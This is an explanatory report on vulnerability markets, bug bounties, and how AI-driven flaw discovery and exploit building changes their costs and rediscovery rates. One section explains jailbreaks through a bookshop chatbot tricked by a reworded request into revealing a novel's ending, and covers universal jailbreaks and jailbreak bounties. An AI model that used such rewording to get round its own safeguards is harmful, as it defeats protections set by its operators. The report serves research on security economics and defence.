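# How Cheaper Discovery Changes Vulnerability Markets and Bounty Programs for AI Flaws

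## Software flaws, AI model flaws and what a finder can do with them

A vulnerability is a defect in software that an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as the rule that a web page may not read the files on a visitor's computer. Every large program contains some. This report calls the people and organisations that discover them finders. They include the vendor's own engineers, independent researchers, security firms, intelligence agencies and criminals. Some finders sell what they know. Netscape offered $1,000 for flaws in its browser as early as 1995, and many vendors now run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reports and usually reward only the first valid report of each flaw. Other buyers pay for knowledge of flaws so that they can break into systems.

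AI has recently increased the supply of known software flaws. According to Mozilla figures cited in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), Anthropic's model Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Companies that sell AI models have also begun to pay for a different kind of flaw, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards.

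### From defect to exploit chain

A browser might have a mistake in the code that displays pictures. The code reads the picture's size from the start of the image file, reserves enough memory for that many pixels and then copies the pixels in, but it never checks whether the file contains more pixels than the stated size allows. If someone builds a file with a stated size of ten pixels and puts ten thousand in it, the browser writes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever it had stored there.

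Perhaps nobody notices the flaw for years, until a researcher, or an AI model reading the source code, spots the missing check. This suspicion is a candidate report. It may be wrong, because another routine may reject such files before they reach the faulty code. The report becomes a validated finding once somebody builds the bad image, loads it, sees the browser crash and confirms that a stranger's web page could cause the same crash.

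A crash by itself does little harm. To do more, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. In this example, the attacker must choose the surplus pixels so exactly that the overwritten memory makes the browser run the attacker's instructions. Some crashes can't be exploited this way. Even when one can, the attacker is still confined to the sandbox, a walled-off process in which modern browsers handle web pages and which can't reach the user's files. Escaping it requires another vulnerability, in the sandbox or the underlying operating system, and the attacker also needs a way to bring the victim to the page. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities to achieve a goal such as reading the victim's messages.

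A flaw is a zero-day while the vendor does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. Once the flaw is public, security people call it an n-day, and attackers can still use it against any machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

Pesoli and colleagues object that public debate calls all these things "bugs" and treats every count of bugs as economically equivalent. One forgotten check can yield several goods, and buyers pay very different prices for them. A bare candidate report is worth little to anyone, because most of it has yet to be validated. The browser's vendor will pay for a validated finding, and would like a file that reproduces the crash and an explanation of the cause. It treats an exploit as evidence that the flaw deserves attention before others. A government agency that wants to read a suspect's phone cannot use a crash. It pays for an exploit chain that works reliably on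 current versions, does not alert the target, and is unknown to the vendor.

### The buyers, and the finder's other options

*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) divides the trade in flaws by legality. In the white market, which includes bug bounties, buyers and sellers who know each other's identity trade flaws legally so that vendors can fix them. The grey market is also generally legal, but its customers may want to use what they buy in attacks. Its typical firm is a broker that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. On the black market, criminal groups buy exploits, stolen data and attacks for hire.

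Governments can have more than one role. *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) points out that a government can find flaws, coordinate their repair, and also acquire them and keep them secret for espionage. Some governments have a formal procedure, called a vulnerability equities process, for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

The finder of the picture flaw can report it to the vendor, for a bounty if there is one or for credit if there is not. She can sell it. She can use it herself, which is a crime for most purposes. She can publish the details at once, which is called full disclosure. Its supporters hope that publicity will force a quick fix, but attackers can read the details too. Or she can keep quiet, because reporting is not worth the trouble, because she fears legal action from the vendor, or because she expects the flaw to be useful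 later. Money is not the only influence on her choice. Silfversten and colleagues, who interviewed people from bounty platforms, vendors and universities, rank finders' internal motives above external rewards.

Some of these options reduce the value of others. A vulnerability is information, which several parties can use without using it up, so a finder could in principle sell it to a broker and later report it to the vendor. The vendor's fix would make the broker's purchase worthless.

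Waiting is also risky. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, his account of trying to sell two exploits, Miller (2007) writes that a flaw's value can fall from very high to almost nothing in an instant and without warning, if another finder announces it or an unrelated update happens to make it unusable. A finder who plans to claim a bounty faces a similar but milder risk, because whoever reports second usually earns nothing.

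### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

Most researchers who report a flaw follow a convention called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the vendor or a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which passes the report to the vendor. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. In the browser's case, an engineer reproduces the crash, adds the missing check, makes sure that ordinary pictures still display and ships an update. The vendor publishes a description of the flaw only after the update ships.

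A disclosure policy gives outsiders a way to report flaws they happen to find, and it doesn't require the vendor to pay them. A bounty program invites outsiders to look for flaws, usually in a specified part of the vendor's systems, and offers payment for finding them.

The length of the embargo is a compromise. Silfversten and colleagues reason that the vendor could take as long as it liked if no one else could ever find the flaw. Because others can, each additional week raises the chance of a leak, an independent discovery or an attack. But publishing before the fix is ready leaves users exposed to a flaw that everybody can read about. The compromise gets harder when many companies must coordinate, as they had to over Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected nearly all modern computer chips.

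Keeping a flaw secret with no plan to fix it can end much worse. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for its own operations. The exploit leaked in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many machines did not have it.

### Jailbreaks and other model-safety flaws

AI models can fail even when nobody has forgotten a check. Suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot politely refuses to say. The customer then asks for a proofreader's checklist of factual claims in the last chapter, and the chatbot includes the murderer's name in the list. The second request is a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards are meant to block.

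A jailbreak that gets a bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of one novel may not work for any other. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests. An example would be a paragraph that, pasted above any question, gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of any book in the shop. The wider term, model-safety flaw, covers any repeatable way in which a model or its safeguards fail to prevent harm. It would include a filter that catches spoilers in English but misses them in Welsh, even if no customer had tried to get around it. For commercial models, the forbidden requests include more serious ones, such as help with making weapons.

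In the bookshop example, the customer was allowed to type, the program ran as its engineers had written it, and nobody got into anyone else's account. None of this resembles a break-in, which helps explain why ordinary bounties tend to leave jailbreaks out. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third of the companies had no reporting channel. Where policies addressed particular kinds of flaw, jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 91% for flaws defined by conventional security goals.

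A few AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have nevertheless offered money for universal jailbreaks, for reasons similar to a software vendor's. Anyone with an account can search for a jailbreak, and the company's own testers can try only a small part of what millions of users might type. An outsider who finds a jailbreak and has nobody to report it to may well post it online. The companies prioritize universal jailbreaks because just one can bypass a whole class of refusals.

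### Why economists think the market works badly

In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin in December 2005, Böhme observed that information about vulnerabilities is valuable but that the market for it is "neither structured nor liquid". Miller, describing the market from a seller's side, gives two reasons for this that have little to do with how new the market was.

A seller cannot safely show a flaw to a buyer before the sale, because a buyer who sees it no longer needs to pay for it. Even a description can reveal too much. Miller gives the example of a flaw in a file-server program. If the seller reveals that it works without a password and involves a certain kind of memory error, the buyer need only search the small amount of code that runs before login. A buyer who uses an AI model to search presumably needs less information. Demonstrating an exploit on the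 seller's machine proves nothing, since the seller may have rigged it, and on the buyer's machine the buyer can record the attack. In Miller's workaround, the two sides meet in person. The buyer installs a clean system from the buyer's own discs onto the seller's hardware, and the seller attacks it over a cable, then takes the hardware home. Miller concedes that this is slow and expensive and that a determined cheat could still beat it.

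The buyer cannot be sure of exclusivity, meaning that nobody else knows the flaw. A seller who hands over every file still remembers what was in them. A contract can promise a refund if the seller talks, but it is hard to prove that the seller did. Dave Aitel, whose company bought vulnerabilities, said of the experience, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

A finder could avoid both difficulties by trading on the flaw without handing it over. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes a survey in which Böhme compared five kinds of market and viewed exploit derivatives favorably. These contracts pay out if a given security event occurs, so a finder could buy them cheaply, publish the flaw and collect. Miller doubted that enough traders would take part, and expected those who did to copy any well-known researcher who started buying.

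Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether a market for flaws helps the people who use the software. They modeled a then-new type of firm that paid finders for flaws and warned only its own subscribers. The model has one flaw, one well-meaning finder, one attacker and one such firm. Let *a* be the chance that the finder discovers the flaw during the product's life, and *b* the attacker's chance. The finder discovers it first with probability *a*(1 − *b*/2), and the attacker with probability *b*(1 − *a*/2). If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the finder is first 48% of the time, the attacker is first 28% of the time, and nobody finds the flaw the remaining 24%. Both sides can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost that grows with the square of the effort.

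Paying finders brings in more reports and also leads attackers to put in less work, because they are less likely to find the flaw first. But once the firm that buys the flaw has protected its subscribers, it gains by leaking it, since attacks on everyone else make a subscription worth more. Kannan and Telang conclude that users almost always do worse under this market than under a CERT-type body that pays finders nothing and warns everyone. Banning leaks helps, but even then the market does better than the CERT-type body only under certain conditions. A publicly funded body that paid finders and warned everyone would always do better than the market. The firm they modelled is a monopolist selling protection, so the result applies only by analogy to brokers who sell exploits. The analogy is fairly close, because a broker's exploits also keep their value only while other people stay exposed.

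The same model includes the cost of effort, which Kannan and Telang set equal for both sides and which matters more now than it did in 2005. When it falls, finder and attacker both search harder. The flaw becomes more likely to reach the people who would fix it, but also more likely to reach the attacker first, and less likely to stay undiscovered. Their model has no broker bidding for the flaw, no second researcher racing for the bounty and no vendor with ten thousand reports to read. With these included, which of the finder's payoffs would rise or fall if finding a flaw became ten or a hundred times cheaper?

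## What it costs to find a flaw, and which costs AI lowers

Finding a flaw involves several kinds of work, and AI has lowered the cost of some more than others. Pesoli and colleagues, two of whom belong to the security firm Bynario, divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts. For the browser that never checks a picture's size, the first cost is the search that turns up the suspicious code (*G*, for generating candidate reports). The second is building the bad image, watching the browser crash and making sure the flaw is not already on the vendor's list (*V*, for validation). The third is finding out whether an attacker could do more than crash the browser (*I*, for impact), and the fourth is preparing a fix with a test (*R*, for remediation). The fifth is the work the vendor's engineers do to read the report, rank it against others, review the fix and ship it (*T*, for triage).

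total cost = *G* + *V* + *I* + *R* + *T*

The finder usually bears the earlier costs, and the vendor bears the later ones. In free software, the vendor may be a volunteer, for whom *T* is time spent on evenings and weekends.

*G* is mostly the cost of using an AI model. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so a run that read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 cost $15. The campaign's *G* is the cost per run times the number of runs, plus the cost of the machines the model uses for testing.

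Dividing *G* by the number of candidate reports gives a low and misleading figure, because many candidates come to nothing. Pesoli and colleagues instead define

cost per validated finding = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*)

where *N* is the number of candidate reports and *s* is the share of them that prove to be genuine security vulnerabilities. Validation costs *V* = *N* × *h* × *w*, where *h* is the hours it takes to check one report and *w* is what an hour of the checker's time costs. Putting this into the formula splits it in two:

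cost per validated finding = *G* / (*N* × *s*) + (*h* × *w*) / *s*

Spending less on the model lowers only the cost of searching. Suppose checking a report takes an hour, at $150 an hour, and one report in five is genuine. Each validated finding then takes five checks on average, which cost $750 even if the search is free. To reduce that cost, the finder needs reports that are right more often or quicker to check.

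A buyer who wants proof that an attacker could use the flaw pays still more. Requiring this proof adds the cost *I* to the numerator and reduces the denominator to the share of genuine vulnerabilities that prove exploitable. If only one in four is exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs at least four times as much as a validated finding.

### What whole campaigns cost

Some of the most useful public figures come from Anthropic's own searches. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. They ran the model a thousand times, asking it to focus on a different file each time, for a total of under $20,000. The search produced a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash an OpenBSD machine over the network, and "several dozen" other findings. Pesoli and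 colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most about $833 if there were 24, or at most about $417 if there were 48. These figures cover only the search. Anthropic did not publish enough to work out how many of the findings were genuine vulnerabilities or how many hours people spent checking them.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against treating that as the price of the flaw, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. The average run cost less than $20, so if about one run in a thousand leads to this flaw, someone who wanted only this flaw should expect to spend about $20,000. That figure is too high as a price for the flaw, because the same money also bought dozens of other findings. A finder could therefore plan only around the cost of the whole campaign.

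*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a smaller example of the same trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took just over three hours and about $50 to build an exploit against a small, heavily protected JavaScript engine. But Heelan was running four copies in parallel, and puts the true cost nearer $150.

Anthropic published the total cost of using a model to search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In a simulation, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The model found two new vulnerabilities, and its exploits would have taken $3,694. Using the model cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. That comes to $1,738 per vulnerability, including the cost of searching contracts where it found nothing, and leaves a profit of $218 before wages.

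According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code over two weeks in early 2026, and the company sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. So *s* was 19.6%, or about five reports for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The model bill is not public, but they suppose, for illustration, that the search cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. These costs are hypothetical, not what Anthropic or Mozilla actually spent, but they show that checking can easily cost as much as searching.

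Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports described real bugs, so the 19.6% is not a rate of false alarms. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 of them. Most of the other 90 were ordinary defects, worth fixing but of no use to an attacker. Anthropic's researchers began by validating each bug by hand, but while they were confirming and submitting the first, Claude produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged them to send everything in bulk, whether or not they were sure it mattered for security, which moved part of the checking from the finder to the vendor.

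### Where checking has become cheaper

The picture bug is a memory error, a kind of flaw that a machine can confirm. Programmers have long used tools that stop a program the moment it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If the bad image triggers such a tool, the error is real, and no expert has to rely on the model's claim. Carlini and colleagues chose memory errors partly for this reason. They also had another copy of Mythos Preview check whether each reported bug was real and interesting, then sent the most serious reports to human contractors. The contractors' severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 reviewed reports.

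Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a login page admits a user who never typed a password, recognizing the flaw requires understanding what the page was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could often distinguish the intended behavior from the actual behavior, but they no longer had a nearly perfect automatic way to confirm the flaws it reported.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys what AI systems had achieved in vulnerability research by November 7, 2026. AI agents searched a collection of more than 50,000 papers, company reports and maintainers' accounts and scored the results, and two authors reviewed each of the 128 dated achievements in the final map. The team, which includes researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessed how much of each task a human still had to do and how often the results were valid.

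The share of findings that prove real is now far above one in five. Independent security firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6%. In October 2026, a published search system running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, searched a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. With the hours and wages that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for Firefox, raising *s* to 90.6% lowers the cost of checking to between about $55 and $550 per finding.

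A low *s* raises the cost per finding. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, were genuine. At that rate, the same assumptions give a cost of $1,000 to $10,000 per finding. The high rates probably overstate how well the typical finder does because, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, well-funded organizations publish their successes and seldom their failed campaigns. The 90.6% rate also resulted from checking that people skip when they submit a model's first guess.

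### From a crash to a working attack

In early 2026, flaws were much easier to find than to exploit. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities it had already found and asked it to turn them into attacks that could read and write a file on the victim's machine. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it, and that this gave defenders the advantage for now.

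That advantage shrank within weeks. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Starting from a publicly known flaw in Linux, the same model built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, in half a day and for under $1,000. It also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defense and a single flaw is rarely enough to get through them all.

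Triggering a known flaw is easier than exploiting it. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 test environments, each built around a known flaw. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress towards an exploit. In another test, Anthropic gave its models the public fixes for 18 Firefox flaws and asked for an input that triggered each one. Opus 4.5 managed 2, Opus 4.8 managed 11 and Mythos Preview managed 14, the first in about 12 minutes. Vendors need this kind of evidence to reproduce a flaw, so part of the work of proving a report has become very cheap.

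Human help was still a large part of the cost of building an exploit with AI in the spring. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* describes an attack on an outdated version of Google's Chrome browser, which Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron built with Opus 4.6. The model cost $2,283, and Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends, which brought the total to about $6,283. That implies a rate of $200 an hour, so his time cost nearly twice as much as the model. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had attacked a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges". That exploit took over the part of the browser that displays web pages, which is the first step of a full attack.

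A complete chain must also escape the sandbox. The security firm Calif built one against Chrome from five vulnerabilities, using AI tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for most of the work. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, building it took three months of part-time effort, and the exploit was reliable by early June 2026.

In August, XBOW, a firm that sells AI tools for finding flaws, built a Chrome exploit in six days. It combined three vulnerabilities and ran a program on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months. By XBOW's own count, the work cost about $40,000 in AI charges (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*, 2026). The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which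 was publicly available, to search Chrome's code, test ideas and write first drafts of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join.

A team of four working for six to nine months puts in 24 to 36 person-months. At 160 hours a month, and at the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues use for an expert, that work would have cost between $384,000 and $1.44 million. If one researcher worked twelve hours a day for six days, wages would add $7,200 to $18,000 to XBOW's AI bill, for a total of roughly $47,000 to $58,000. On these assumptions, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 8 to 25.

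That sum leaves out the cost of earlier work. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months, so the six days drew on experience that a newcomer would have to pay for. The estimate of the old cost also comes from a company that gains if customers believe the change is large. But Google confirmed all three flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000, so the chain itself is not in doubt. CyberScoop reported that XBOW's earlier bounty hunting did not bring in enough money to cover the cost of running the tool.

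Newer models have exploited more targets. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in controlled tests, Anthropic's Claude copied files off a locked Pixel 9 phone and built exploit chains against the Chrome and Safari browsers and the Windows and Linux operating systems.

An exploit chain still costs far more than a finding. XBOW's AI bill would have paid for 48 to 96 findings at the OpenBSD rates. Its demonstration only opened the calculator from a test version of Chrome, well short of the reliability and stealth that a government buyer pays for. Published experiments like these don't measure the cost of that extra work.

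### The falling price of the same search

Campaigns on different programs are hard to compare, but the security firm Xint gave different models the same task, which was to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's JavaScript. Xint made sure the flaw was not in the models' training data. Its paper *The falling cost of a hack* reports that at first the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. All of these models were generally available.

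The price of finding the flaw fell tenfold from July to September. How fast it fell before July is less clear, because Xint says in one passage that the failed search took place eight months before the latest one, and in another that the flaw was out of reach in May. Xint, like XBOW, sells AI tools that look for flaws.

A more basic problem with these tests is that Xint already knew the flaw was there. It could tell at once whether a model had succeeded, and it didn't pay to search code that turned out to be sound. Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding a known flaw again is a useful test of a tool but a poor measure of what discovery costs, because most of that cost comes from finding the right part of the code. The $4.24 is therefore more comparable to OpenBSD's $50 than to its $20,000. The series is more convincing as a measure of how quickly models are improving at the same task, since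 every model had the same advantage.

A successful run can cost little even when the flaw was previously unknown. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave the model the source code of WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, and a prompt adapted from one that OpenAI had used for a mathematics problem. For about $25, the model found a flaw and built it into an attack that takes over the site. This figure, too, covers only a successful run and leaves out the cost of any failed runs.

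Lbath and colleagues expect costs to keep falling, though more slowly than in the past year. They project that the decline will settle at a factor of 4.7 a year, the rate that the research group Epoch AI measured for AI models in general. If that rate held for searching code, a campaign like the one on OpenBSD would cost about $4,300 after one year and $900 after two. They also find that open-weight models match the leading closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. A finder who uses an open-weight model pays for computing power but pays the developer no per-token fee and does not need the developer's permission.

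### Fixes, and the people who must accept them

AI also writes fixes, and it has had a large effect where vendors use it on their own code. Google says that language models now draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities and that other agents write the accompanying tests, which can save a developer weeks. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google bears all five costs and can cut any of them, because its engineers know what the code is meant to do, have the tests and don't have to persuade anyone else to accept the change.

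An outside finder has no such control over *T*. Lbath and colleagues counted how many reports ended in a fix. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 reports that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic passed them on, and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that sends out far fewer reports, had 82 of its 87 fixed. Low fix rates for automated reports predate language models. From 2019 to 2023, Linux developers fixed 26% of the bugs from syzbot, an automatic testing system, within 90 days. The programs differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports, so Lbath and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to volume. Some of Anthropic's reports were also recent and may still be fixed.

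The time vendors take to fix flaws has hardly changed either. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes flaws on to vendors, gives them 120 days to issue a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome was quicker, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general and 16 to 26 days for those that credit an AI system.

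The public CVE list, which gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifying number, gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, more than double the 39,638 it gained in the same months of 2025. Entries that vendors and software projects made for their own products rose by a factor of 2.8, while those from third parties such as researchers and bounty programs rose by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have so far gained the most from AI discovery. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

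By late 2026, it was cheap to search code, confirm memory errors and, for a vendor working on its own program, draft a fix. A full exploit chain against a well-defended browser had become much cheaper, but still cost tens of thousands of dollars and required an expert to direct the agents. Judging whether a subtle logic error matters, and getting another project's maintainers to review and ship a change, still depended on scarce human attention.

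The technical part of that boundary is shifting within months. In March 2026 Anthropic still described exploitation as the step that held attackers back, and XBOW's chain came five months later. Lbath and colleagues date the first AI systems to match experts at finding and validating flaws without human help to August 2025, and the first to do so at patching to September 2026. The evidence for the patching date is an OpenAI service that writes fixes for partner organizations, which had to undo 0.53% of them. But vendors still take about as long to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative as they did ten years ago.

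## How often a second party finds the same flaw

A secret flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody else finds it and gets it fixed. Suppose the finder of the picture bug sells an exploit to a broker, and a month later a student reports the same missing check to the browser's vendor. The broker's customers lose their access with the next update. If a criminal finds the bug instead, the vendor still doesn't know about it, so the customers keep their access, but the criminal can also attack anyone who uses the browser. The rediscovery rate therefore affects what exclusivity is worth to a buyer and how long an embargo can safely last.

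Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that such coincidences are rare. The estimate they cite, that others find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, dates from 2017.

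### Two studies from 2017

That estimate comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They obtained records of 207 exploits, spanning 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. To get a yearly figure, they imagined an organization that regularly reviews its stock and discards whatever outsiders have found and disclosed. The median share discarded was 5.76% with a review every 365 days and 0.87% with a review every 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was about 40%, although outsiders had had little time to find the most recent flaws.

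Ablon and Bogart also estimated life expectancy, using 127 exploits with usable dates. Many of these were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. To account for this, they fitted a curve that assumes the same risk of exposure every year and extended it until no secrets were left. The estimated average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits lasted at most 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform predicted how long an exploit lasted, though with so few exploits the study could easily have missed a real difference. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average.

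Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 vendor records of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, most of them high-severity or critical. Overall, 12.7% had reports from at least two different parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, published in July 2017, put the share at 15% to 20% within a year. Later that month, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that they had trusted the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those labels came from Google's automatic testing system resubmitting the same crash, or from one person reporting twice. For the October revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand; the Android figures did not change. They also admitted in July that they had overstated their claim that rediscovery of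 the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

The two studies covered different flaws and different searchers. BUSBY wanted flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and about 60% of its collection affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues included serious flaws in open-source projects whether or not an attacker could easily use them. RAND measured how often the public later found flaws that one skilled private team already knew about, and that team may have searched where few others did, using methods few others used. In the vendors' records, both parties were people or companies that report flaws, and bounties drew many of them to the same products. Herr told CyberScoop that the RAND study addressed a different question from his, namely how long a zero-day will stay secret.

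The counting periods also differed. BUSBY's flaws could stay in the sample for years because no vendor was fixing them. Vendors' records effectively cover only the time between the first report and the fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. For an open-source project, this window may be as short as a week. Record-keeping is also uneven. OpenSSL credits only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so the data don't count the best-known double discovery as one.

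Critics found faults in both datasets. Herr and colleagues object that RAND's sample is small and secret, which makes the work hard to check or repeat. Flashpoint, a security firm, makes the same complaint and adds that a rate ranging from under 1% to 40% lacks credibility. That second objection is weak, because the share of flaws found again grows with the length of the interval. Flashpoint makes a stronger point with its example from a dataset of Microsoft's published credits. Nine researchers had found a single 2014 flaw, but one person had also received credit for another flaw through two different bounty programs, so anyone simply counting credits would record two discoveries instead of one.

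### From percentages to yearly rates

Figures for 90 days, one year and 14 years are easier to compare as yearly rates. Assume that a flaw nobody else has found always has the same chance of being found in the coming week, however long it has been secret. If λ is the yearly rate and *t* is the time in years, the share *p* that others have found by then is

*p* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which gives λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*

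where ln is the natural logarithm. RAND's 5.76% a year gives a rate of 0.06. The original range of 15% to 20% gives 0.16 to 0.22, and the corrected range across Chrome, Firefox and Android, 10.8% to 21.9%, gives 0.11 to 0.25.

If secrets become public at a constant rate λ, their average life is 1/λ. A rate of 0.06 implies about 17 years, far longer than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart report from the same collection. A life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 0.145, or 13.5% a year. The two results come from different calculations. The life expectancy leaves out flaws in abandoned software that nobody will fix, while the yearly figure also covers exploits whose status RAND could not establish. The yearly figure of 5.76% is also a median, so it gives little weight to years when many flaws became public at once. Yearly losses varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.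 By the life-expectancy figure, BUSBY's secrets became public about as fast as browser flaws drew a second report, so much of the disagreement between the studies comes from which RAND number people quote.

The Android records show where a constant rate no longer fits the data. The first three shares below are from the original abstract, and the last is from the revision.

| Time since first report | Share of Android flaws reported again | Implied yearly rate |
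|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 13.9% | 0.91 |
| 90 days | 20% | 0.90 |
| 120 days | just over 21% | 0.72 |
| 1 year | 21.9% | 0.25 |

If the rate of the first 90 days had continued, others would have reported about 59% of the flaws by the end of the year. In fact, reports of duplicates almost stopped after four months. (The revision gives 13.9% as the figure for one month, in which case the rate falls from the start. Google supplied the dates only by month.)

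This drop is partly an artefact of the method, because counting stops when a flaw is fixed. It is probably also partly real, because searchers find the easier flaws again first, leaving the harder ones. When someone keeps an Android flaw secret, no fix stops others from finding it, so 21.9% is too low an estimate of the chance that someone else will find it within the first year. But 59% is probably too high, unless the flaw is one of the easier ones to find.

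### Duplicate reports in 2026

The most direct evidence since AI made searching easier comes from people who receive the reports. In April 2026, a maintainer wrote to oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to give up on embargoes. Lang (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his Red Hat team, which handles cryptography in the company's version of Linux, was seeing independent groups that use language models report the same flaw during the embargo. The next day Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, added that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it took to merge a fix.

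Only Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, offered a number. He wrote that his project sees "maybe a third of valid security bugs being reported more than once". He added that the invalid reports had so far each been wrong in a different way.

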